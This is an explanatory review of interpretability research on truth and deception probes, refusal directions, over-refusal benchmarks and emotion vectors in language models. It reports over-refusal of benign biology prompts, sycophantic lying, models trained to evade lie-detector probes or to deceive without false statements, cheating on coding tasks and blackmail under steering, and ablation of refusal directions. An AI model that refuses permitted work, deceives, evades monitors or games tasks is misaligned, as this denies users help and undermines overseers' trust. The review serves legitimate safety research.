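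The two-direction account seems to hold only at intermediate layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements sorted negated ones almost perfectly backwards. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, t_G and t_P explained about equal shares of the variation related to truth. In later layers, t_G explained the larger share. This is consistent with *Social Priors* (2026), where t_G at layer 49 of Qwen3-32B perfectly separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated.

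### How far one direction generalises

Poulis and colleagues measured generalisation by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one (0.5 is chance). At layer 25, a direction derived from sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on statements about cities. But a direction derived from statements that count how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 when the statements listed five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements gave directions almost orthogonal to the originals in many layers.

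*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) took low similarity between probes for different tasks as evidence against a universal truth signal. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, object that two probes can miss a shared direction that exists. They also object to the ordinary cosine, because most of the thousands of dimensions hardly vary and add only noise. They weight it by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

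cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

In Llama-3.3-70B, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, and the ordinary cosine for 56%.

Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. They failed on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again as a user who claimed relevant expertise and stated an answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. These may not be lies, since a model might honestly defer to someone with a PhD in the subject.

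The probes also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest and the researchers counted true statements as lies. A probe that detects literal truth should score near 0 in this test, and one that detects whether the model is doing what the user expects should score near 1. The probes scored close to 0.5, so they did not clearly track either.

A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has a range of truth directions, from universal ones to ones that work in a single domain. A researcher who trains a probe on only one kind of truth may well miss the universal ones.

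### Steering towards truthful answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, aimed at truthfulness as a benchmark scores it. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B (a head is one of several units that work in parallel in a layer's attention part), and the best was 83.3% accurate at telling true answers from false ones. They then steered the 48 best heads at every new token, adding to each

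α × σ × θ

where θ is the head's difference-in-means direction, scaled to length 1, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α is 15.

The share of truthful answers rose from 31.6% to 49.1% in LLaMA-7B. In two versions trained to follow instructions, it rose from 32.7% to 66.6% (Alpaca) and from 55.6% to 88.6% (Vicuna). The benchmark counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so its main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Vicuna's score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

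These models are from 2023, and even then the gains were less impressive than they first appear. Without steering, LLaMA-7B was truthful 49.5% of the time when the prompt included example questions and answers. When the model had to rank given answers instead of writing its own, steering barely raised its score, from 25.7% to 25.9%, so steering may have changed how the model answers more than what it treats as true.

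Ying and colleagues later found that steering Llama-3.1-8B along most domain-specific truth directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers to factual questions, but steering along the most general truth direction slightly reduced it. The general direction also captured the difference between sycophantic and other answers, which may explain the reduction.

### Deception probes

A deception probe has to judge what the model itself writes, so its training data needs examples of the model lying. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests probes on Liars' Bench, a dataset that counts a reply as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. The model's usual answer stands in for its belief. But a probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie, as with Zou and colleagues' honesty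 prompts.

Role-play raises a similar difficulty, because a model playing a flat-earther says false things without trying to deceive anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on personas who contradict the facts and reported failures. It also found that probes trained on bare factual statements, such as those of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, can perform poorly on chat text.

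*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on simple facts and tested them on ten deception datasets. It argues for choosing probes to suit the type of deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) instead used one broad dataset of 163,016 transcripts labelled for knowing falsehoods. It reports that the resulting probes detect sabotage, and also deception that the model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. For almost all the models tested, other models had written every transcript, so the probes learned from each model's activations as it read other models' falsehoods.

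The hardest test for lie detectors is on models trained to lie. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the lying, all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney then trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite, and every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adds that training can teach a model to evade a probe.

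Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably deceive without saying anything false. The estate agent with the termites could truthfully tell a buyer that the last inspection found nothing, without mentioning that the inspection took place before the termites arrived.

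## Refusal directions

Chat models decline some requests, usually with a sentence such as "Sorry, I can't help with that". Developers train them to do this mainly to stop people from using them to cause harm. Refusals are convenient for testing directions because they are much easier to recognise in a reply than emotions or beliefs.

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in 13 open chat models by taking the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from the activations made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

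Neither result shows what the direction represents. The models mostly refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, so the difference in means combines whatever represents harm with whatever represents refusing, and it may include other things. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that removing such a direction also lowered TruthfulQA scores in all seven models they tested, for example from 61.1 to 52.8 in Gemma 2 9B.

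### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected cases where a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, so that they could separate harm from refusal. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. At each position, they checked whether the activations for these cases were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for answered harmless ones.

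At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues therefore took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second.

The researchers note that the model may instead have misjudged the unusual requests, which would also explain the grouping at the end of the prompt. In that case, both positions could represent harmfulness. Steering harmless requests doesn't settle this, because adding either direction made the models refuse them. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but that is weak evidence that they have separate functions.

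A better test needs a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it call for different answers. Zhao and colleagues described a request to the model, such as how to make a cake, and asked whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not.

| Request described | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
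|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about the cake to "Certainly", the opposite of how a refusal begins, so this direction can't work just by making refusal words more likely. The refusal direction's effect on the cake question is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer and a typical refusal word. Its effect is clearer on the bomb question, where adding it made the model answer that a bomb could not cause harm, as one would expect if the direction mainly promotes refusal words.

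A direction named after a behaviour may therefore represent a judgement that comes before the behaviour. If researchers had found the harmfulness direction first and only checked that adding it produced refusals, they might well have called it the refusal direction. Similarly, a direction that makes a model's replies more cautious might represent fear or an assessment that the situation is dangerous.

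The harmfulness reading can also be a better guide than the model's behaviour to whether a request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues used it to detect harmful requests that rely on persuasion to avoid a refusal. In Qwen2, it identified 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests changed the reading little. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do.

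Work from 2026 mostly supports the separation between recognising harm and refusing. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), steering Llama 3.1 towards recognising harm in ambiguous prompts rarely made it refuse. In 90.5% of cases it wrote something dark with a warning. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction did produce refusals, so whether recognising harm leads to refusal probably depends on the model and the kind of prompt. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model in which harm detection was strongest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal grew much larger in later layers. The model detected harm in every language tested but refused less consistently in some, which is hard to explain if detection and refusal are the same.

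Producing harmful text may involve yet another mechanism. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a model's ability to write harmful content and its ability to refuse can each be impaired without impairing the other.

### What the refusal decision uses

A model could refuse a request because it represents the request as wrong in a broad moral sense, or because of a narrower signal about harm. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested these two explanations in OLMo-3-7B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Reblitz-Richardson used three sets of moral and neutral texts to find three directions that together span a "moral subspace".

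The main experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests. Reblitz-Richardson replaced part of the activation for one request with the same part from the other, and measured how much of the difference in the model's response carried over. As the replaced part grew from a single harm direction to the whole moral subspace, the effect on the model's moral judgements kept increasing, but the effect on refusal stayed about the same as with the harm direction alone. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal was outside the moral subspace.

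This result may be specific to OLMo. In a smaller comparison, refusal in Llama-3.1-8B did depend on broad moral content, and the sample was too small to tell whether the same was true of Qwen2.5-7B.

At the token just before the reply, OLMo's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with a direction for moral judgement. Two unrelated directions would often have a similarity this large, because the activations there vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and 95% of the random comparisons fell below 0.41. The value is therefore weak evidence for Reblitz-Richardson's reading that the model actively separates the two. The intervention gives better evidence, since removing the refusal direction hardly changed the model's score on moral judgement, which went from 0.75 to 0.73.

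The refusal direction also seems to come largely from the training that turns a text predictor into a chat model. The same contrast between requests gave a direction in the base model (the model before that training), but its cosine with the final refusal direction was only 0.155. This is above chance, since 95% of matched random directions scored below 0.070. For the moral subspace, the similarity before and after the same training was 0.757. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence to the contrary. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues found that base models already refuse fairly often, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in them.

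### More than one refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues' direction is enough to produce refusal, but other directions can produce it too. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for them by optimisation instead of by contrasting prompts. They looked for directions that increase refusal when added, reduce it when removed, and leave answers to ordinary requests unchanged.

They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

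r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular refusal directions. The coefficients can't be negative because subtracting a refusal direction works against refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, although directions from the larger cones were less reliable.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activations also aligned less with the other in later layers, because those layers compute their outputs from the altered activations. They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions nearly met this standard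 and still influenced refusal, though each new one had a weaker effect than the last.

These directions may be less distinct than they seem, because Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all of them towards the same example replies. An optimiser can also find directions that change the model's behaviour when someone steers it along them but that the model rarely uses otherwise. However, Wollschläger and colleagues showed that the wording of a prompt can change the model's activations along one of the independent directions.

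Several routes can lead to the same behavior, which limits what a steering experiment can show about any concept. For example, even if adding a direction for desperation made a model cheat, the model might usually cheat for reasons unrelated to that direction.

Joad and colleagues extended the search to refusals unrelated to safety. They extracted 11 directions. Ten came from requests that a model should decline, such as those that involve crime or hate speech, are missing information, or assume that the model has a body. The other came from harmless requests that look harmful. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6.

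The method alone could produce that range, which would otherwise suggest partial overlap. Ten of the 11 directions are calculated by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the averages for two refusal categories and the harmless prompts are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless corner to the other two then meet at 60°, which is a cosine of 0.5, even though the two categories are no more similar to each other than to harmless prompts. The same problem affects any set of emotion vectors measured against one shared neutral average.

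Steering along the 11 directions had similar effects. Joad and colleagues chose test prompts so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. At the reported strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful requests and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. Differences between the directions would be hard to see when nearly everything is refused. In Qwen-7B, however, the direction for incomplete requests left refusal at about 50%.

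The directions differed more in how the refusals were worded. Directions from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, and those from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Removing the safety direction largely stopped safety refusals, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core and that further features affect their style and subject.

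### Tests for over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a request that the model could answer safely and helpfully. *XSTest* (2023) tests for it with short questions that look dangerous but aren't, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

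*OR-Bench* (2024) generates its prompts automatically, so its test is much larger, at 80,000 prompts. It also counts refusals in borderline cases as over-refusal, such as declining to tell a shopkeeper which common shoplifting methods to look out for. A separate set of 600 toxic prompts tests whether models still refuse when they should. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends XSTest to 580 prompts of 12 types and adds conversations with several turns.

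According to the XSTest paper, a failure on the test reveals a specific weakness, but a good score doesn't show that a model handles safe requests well in general. Results from 2026 support this. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found that six commercial models scored almost perfectly on the classic over-refusal tests. But in *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts in 91.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. These figures come from only 12 prompts, each repeated five times.

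A refusal rate also gives little information about why a request failed. In commercial products, a separate classifier may block a request before the model answers, so Jordan counted these blocks separately. When the model itself over-refuses, it may have represented a harmless request as harmful, or refused it despite representing it as harmless. The harmless requests refused in Zhao and colleagues' experiment mostly fit the second description.

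Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied Llama-3.1-8B on legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as identifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". The direction for mistakenly refusing these tasks (over-refusal) differed from task to task. Its cosine similarity with the direction for refusing harmful requests averaged 0.41, but both directions are calculated by subtracting the same average, which tends to raise the cosine. Removing the direction for harmful requests reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones, so the two kinds of refusal don't share a single cause that a developer could weaken.

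### Refusing because the model doesn't know

A model may also decline because it can't answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared this with refusal on safety grounds. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, and the four prompts in each set share a topic and format. In one set, a user might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, which the model can't know, or of a real private individual, which it shouldn't give out. The other two prompts are controls, one for each of these requests, and are nearly identical to them except that the model can properly answer.

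Across six models, the knowledge-refusal and safety-refusal directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. This is better evidence of a shared component than Joad and colleagues' cosine similarities, because each type of refusal has its own controls.

The overlap was less symmetrical when Son and colleagues tested it with probes. A probe trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate at telling knowledge refusals from their controls, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. Another possibility is that the knowledge probe had partly learned to detect made-up names, which would not help it detect safety refusals.

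The two types diverged most in the final layers. Under the logit lens, the shared direction promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. But the late divergence may only reflect the choice of words for the reply, since the model must have distinguished a fictional person from a private one earlier to select the right grounds.

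Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders trained on a base model to find directions that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions changed whether the chat model declined to answer, so they may be a source of knowledge refusals. Chat training apparently reused an existing signal, whereas the safety-refusal direction in OLMo was mostly new.

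Not recognising a name is a reason to expect failure, but neither study measured whether the model expected to fail. A direction that tracked expected failure should respond to the request for a fictional person's phone number. It should respond much less to the request for a real person's number if the model knows the number, because the model could then answer but shouldn't.

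## Emotion vectors and what they represent

Language models infer what the people in a text feel, and they also write text with an emotional tone. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), Tak and colleagues probed models for appraisals, which are judgements about a situation, such as whether someone is to blame for a loss. One psychological theory holds that these judgements give rise to emotions, and Tak and colleagues argue that models infer emotions through something like them. According to a summary by Sofroniew and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced the emotional tone of a model's output to particular neurons and attention heads, and changed the tone by intervening on them.

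In a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues examine what emotion vectors represent and when they are active. Steering with these vectors changes how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheats on coding tasks, and the interpretation of that result depends on what the vectors represent.

### From 205,200 stories to 171 vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotion concepts, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "smug". For each word and each of 100 topics, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion, for a total of 205,200. The researchers told Claude in the prompt not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations and thoughts.

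The researchers then ran Claude on the stories and averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is

vₑ = (average over stories about e) − (average over all 171 emotions)

Finally, they removed the main components of neutral dialogues from every vector. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

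The stories seem to show the intended emotions. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had the same Claude model write a new set of stories with the same prompt, and judged that 298 of the 300 sampled clearly depicted the intended emotion.

Using the same topics for every emotion controls for the premise of a story, but not for what else happens in it. For example, in a "desperate" story about finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop, the character's rent cheque has bounced and his phone is cut off, while in a "happy" story on the same topic, he has been whistling since he left home. The "desperate" vector may therefore partly represent debts and deadlines. Some words on the list, such as "trapped", "stuck" and "safe", describe a person's situation as much as a feeling.

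### Testing for more than vocabulary

Under the logit lens, each vector mostly promotes words related to its emotion. The "sad" vector promotes "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the "desperate" vector promotes "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". The prompt for the stories banned the word "desperate", so the vector's link to that word probably doesn't come from the stories' vocabulary. "Bankrupt" describes a circumstance that often leads to desperation.

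Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog died that morning. They measured the activation of each emotion vector at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The vector for the intended emotion was generally strongly active. The "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages, including one from a user who said someone was breaking into their home. That user expresses no love, so the activation probably reflects the sympathetic reply Claude was about to write.

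The painkiller prompts vary the dose and keep almost every other word the same. As the dose in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" rises to a dangerous level, the reading on the "afraid" vector rises and the "calm" reading falls. In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. Early layers show no systematic difference between the two doses at the digit that differs. In later layers, the "terrified" reading is higher for the larger dose, even on the user's own words. The user isn't terrified, so the vector must be responding to the danger or to how someone would react to it.

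The vectors might also contain the plots of the stories. To check this, the researchers steered Claude with 12 of the vectors while it answered the question "What just happened?". Claude still replied that it lacked context, and didn't describe any story events. This rules out specific plots, but not general circumstances such as having no money.

The vectors are much better at finding emotional passages than at picking out individual words. Hollowell rebuilt the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, and ran the vectors over 47,274 documents. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the token with the highest reading was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often. The highest reading fell on the emotion word itself in only 9 of the 148 top documents that contained it. Models often gather the sentiment of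 a phrase at punctuation, so some of these peaks may be meaningful, but the token with the highest reading is poor evidence by itself of what a vector represents.

### Geometry

The first principal component of Claude's 171 vectors explains 26% of the variance between them and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. A 1977 study collected human ratings for 45 of these emotions, and their positions on this component have a correlation of 0.81 with rated pleasantness. The second component explains 15% of the variance and has a correlation of 0.66 with rated arousal. (Some of the paper's charts give 27% and 14%.)

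Most of the variance, 59%, lies outside this plane. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters, "proud" and "triumphant" fell in the same cluster as "vengeful" and "spiteful". The two pairs differ in valence, but both involve rivalry.

Sofroniew and colleagues consider the geometry a sanity check and expected simple word embeddings to show something similar. Hollowell tested this on Gemma by averaging the stories' token embeddings, the fixed vectors that enter the model's first layer. "Afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The correlation with human ratings was 0.48 for valence and 0.18 for arousal, compared with 0.72 and 0.67 two-thirds of the way through the model. Much of the valence structure therefore reflects which words the stories use, while most of the arousal structure appears only after the model's layers have processed those words.

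Hollowell also explains why Sun and colleagues, who used 27 emotions, found no single component for arousal. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on random sets of 27 emotions from the full list, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three sets. Because the arousal axis depends this much on which emotions a researcher includes, it is weak evidence that the model itself organises emotions by arousal.

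### The emotion relevant to the coming text

Sofroniew and colleagues describe Claude's emotion vectors as "local" because they mainly track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. The vectors don't fit well with the everyday idea of an emotion as a state that lasts for a while and belongs to someone.

Eight messages were written so that the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express. In one, a user cheerfully reports putting all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The emotion vector readings at the end of the user's message and at the colon before the reply correlated at only 0.11.

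The researchers then let Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply. Average readings during the reply correlated at 0.87 with those at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message. So by the time Claude starts to write, its activations already contain much of the reply's emotional tone. The evidence comes from only eight prompts. The three correlations probably don't come from the same set of readings, because if two of them are 0.11 and 0.87, the third can be at most about 0.59, which is the value reported.

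The vectors also track different things at different layers. When a user says they are *not* feeling some emotion, the early layers respond to the emotion word almost as if the "not" were absent, but the reading drops to near zero by the late layers. In another test, a user says that things with their partner have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. Early layers respond differently to "hard" and "good", but their readings hardly differ during the party description. Late-layer readings still differ during the description, and the gap in the "happy" reading is large again at the colon before the reply.

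Claude can also retrieve an emotion when it becomes relevant again. The researchers wrote 16 texts in which two people have different emotions. When a later word such as "her" refers to one of them, the late layers represent that person's emotion again, while the representation of the other person's emotion stays weak.

### Present speaker and other speaker

To find out whether Claude represents its own emotions separately from the human's, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, randomly choosing each speaker's emotion. For every emotion, they extracted vectors for the human's emotion and for the Assistant's, measuring each once on the human's turns and once on the Assistant's turns.

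The vector for the Assistant's anger during the Assistant's turns was very similar to the vector for the human's anger during the human's turns. Both represent the anger of whoever is speaking. The vectors for the human's and the Assistant's anger while listening were also similar to each other. But the speaker vectors were nearly orthogonal to the listener vectors. The original vectors from the stories are closer to the speaker vectors.

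Steering also supports the view that the speaker's and listener's emotions have separate representations, for which near-orthogonality alone would be weak evidence. After the message "Hi, Claude.", adding the vector for a frightened speaker made Claude write that it didn't know what to do and needed help, while adding the vector for a frightened listener made it write "You're safe."

The listener vectors also seem to contain part of the speaker's reaction. The vector for an angry listener is closest to the speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. Across all emotions, high-arousal listener vectors tend to match lower-arousal speaker vectors (a correlation of −0.47), as if one person were calming the other. Valence shows no such pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that some of this may come from how Claude wrote the dialogues, which may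 have been more convincing when the two randomly chosen emotions suited each other.

These vectors aren't specific to the Assistant. When Sofroniew and colleagues replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, they got nearly the same vectors. A high "desperate" reading while Claude is writing therefore comes from the same direction that represents desperation in a character from a novel. When Claude writes a story, the readings reflect its characters' emotions, and afterwards they may go back to reflecting the Assistant's tone. Sofroniew and colleagues add that the model could still have an Assistant-specific representation that they didn't find.

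### The search for a lasting emotional state

The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state in Claude, like the sadness of someone who has just had terrible news and stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. They trained a probe to recognise a speaker's emotion even when it didn't affect what the speaker was saying. They generated dialogues covering 15 emotions, each beginning with a description of one speaker's emotion. The speaker then expressed the emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated.

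| What the speaker does | Probe accuracy (chance is 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

These accuracies are far above chance, but the researchers measured them on held-out dialogues of the same kinds they used for training. On ordinary documents, the probe's readings were very low, and the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. The probe was also least accurate on neutral topics, which are arguably the clearest test of whether a state persists when it isn't relevant.

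This failure has several possible explanations. Claude may have no lasting emotional state, or it may represent one in a way that a linear probe can't read. It could also store the information in its attention keys and values, which are vectors it computes for each token and uses to find and retrieve information when processing later tokens. In that case, Claude could keep a consistent tone throughout a conversation by repeatedly looking up the same emotion, without any activation staying high in between.

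Sofroniew and colleagues took dialogues in which a speaker hides one emotion behind another, and extracted vectors for the hidden emotion. These "emotion deflection vectors" mostly activate when a text implies an emotion that the speaker denies or doesn't express, as when someone says "I am not angry" in a situation that would make most people angry. Steering with the sadness deflection vector made a grieving character say "I'm fine." The anger deflection vector also activates when a user insults Claude and Claude answers calmly, while the ordinary "angry" vector does not.

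The vector's behaviour in other texts suggests that it represents the act of not expressing anger. Claude's calm reply would involve this whether or not Claude was angry, so the result doesn't show that Claude was hiding anger. The deflection vectors also respond to some strongly positive prompts, and the researchers can't explain why.

### Replications in open models

Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, so outside researchers have tested the results on open models. Hollowell's replication follows the original most closely, using the same 171 words, story prompt and number of stories. The model it tests, Gemma 2 27B, is a base model, so training as an assistant can't be necessary for this geometry. This agrees with Sofroniew and colleagues' comparison of Claude before and after that training, in which the readings on neutral prompts had a correlation of 0.83.

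van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller models and had each of them write its own set of stories, with nine per emotion. They ran both models on both sets. The table shows correlations with human ratings.

| Model | Valence (first component) | Arousal (second component) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 0.72 | 0.67 |
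| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The figures for the two smaller models are the best from any layer and either set of stories, so they are probably somewhat inflated. With the stories that Apertus wrote, the correlation for arousal reached only 0.17 in Apertus and 0.21 in Gemma. The depth at which valence appears also varies. In Apertus, the correlation for valence is near zero in the first half of the model and then rises sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, with the Apertus stories, the correlation peaks early and falls to near zero by layer 18.

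Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, despite the correlation of 0.67, because the result depends on the number of emotions and the layer. With only 45 rated emotions, the difference between 0.72 and 0.81 for valence could easily be due to chance.

The project *Gemotions* repeated the procedure on a compressed 4-bit version of Gemma 4 31B, using 171,000 stories written by Google's Gemini. The first component was again valence and explained 32% to 39% of the variance, depending on the layer. The second ran from "stubborn" and "vindictive" to "serene" and "nostalgic". The project considers this a poor match for arousal, but it based that judgment on the words at each end and gives no correlation with human ratings. It also tried to replicate a steering result on blackmail, but the unsteered model already blackmailed in 86% of trials, which left little room for an increase.

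Even GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, has a direction that separates frightening situations from calm ones, but steering along it mostly makes such a small model repeat itself or produce nonsense.

These replications support the existence of a valence axis in very different models, but they give much less evidence about locality or separate speakers. Hollowell tested the 12 implied-emotion messages on Gemma, taking readings at the user's last token, and the intended emotion never had the highest raw reading. Subtracting each vector's average reading improved the results a lot, but Hollowell made that change only after seeing the first result.

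### Emotions or situations?

Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that these results fit two hypotheses. The first, which is close to Sofroniew and colleagues' own view, is that the model has representations that work like emotions and drive its behaviour. The second is that the model represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain or whether anyone is watching, and that emotion vectors pick up part of this because people describe situations in emotional language. A "desperate" vector would then stand in for something like "an agent under pressure with no way out".

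The extraction method can't separate an emotion from the circumstances that accompany it, because any representation that differs between desperate stories and other stories will contribute to the vector. In the pawn shop stories, the desperate character also has fewer options, so a representation of having few options would contribute too. The method also misses anything unrelated to the chosen emotion words. The 171 vectors add up to zero, so they span at most 170 dimensions, while the residual stream of Gemma 2 27B, for example, has 4,608.

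Peiris's other evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, steering with negative emotions such as paranoia made the model stop and think before destructive actions, but so did steering towards a "perfectionist" personality, which isn't an emotion. Peiris suggests that both put the model into a careful, risk-aware context. In another case, the model tried to prove something unprovable. Its "desperate" reading rose, then dropped when it settled on a trivial trick, and its "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris considers a "satisfied" reading for a wrong answer an anomaly for the emotion hypothesis.

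The proof example is less convincing than the first one, because a student who wrongly believes a proof works will feel satisfied too. A functional emotion only has to follow what the model represents as true. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused cheating, steering with the desperation vector should make the text look desperate, and often the text doesn't. But people can act out of desperation and still write calmly.

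Some of Sofroniew and colleagues' results are evidence against the view that emotion vectors represent only situations, although they weren't designed to answer Peiris. The texts about two people with different emotions name each emotion but describe little or no situation, and the matching vectors still respond. Many of the "calm" stories put a calm character in an unwelcome situation, such as a cancelled party, so the "calm" vector can't just represent things going well. The painkiller prompts fit either hypothesis, since the larger dose changes both the danger and the fear it would normally cause.

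The two hypotheses may also be less distinct than Peiris suggests. In appraisal theory, desperation arises partly from judging that one has few options left, so we would expect a model that had learned about human emotions to represent both the judgment and the emotion, and to connect them.

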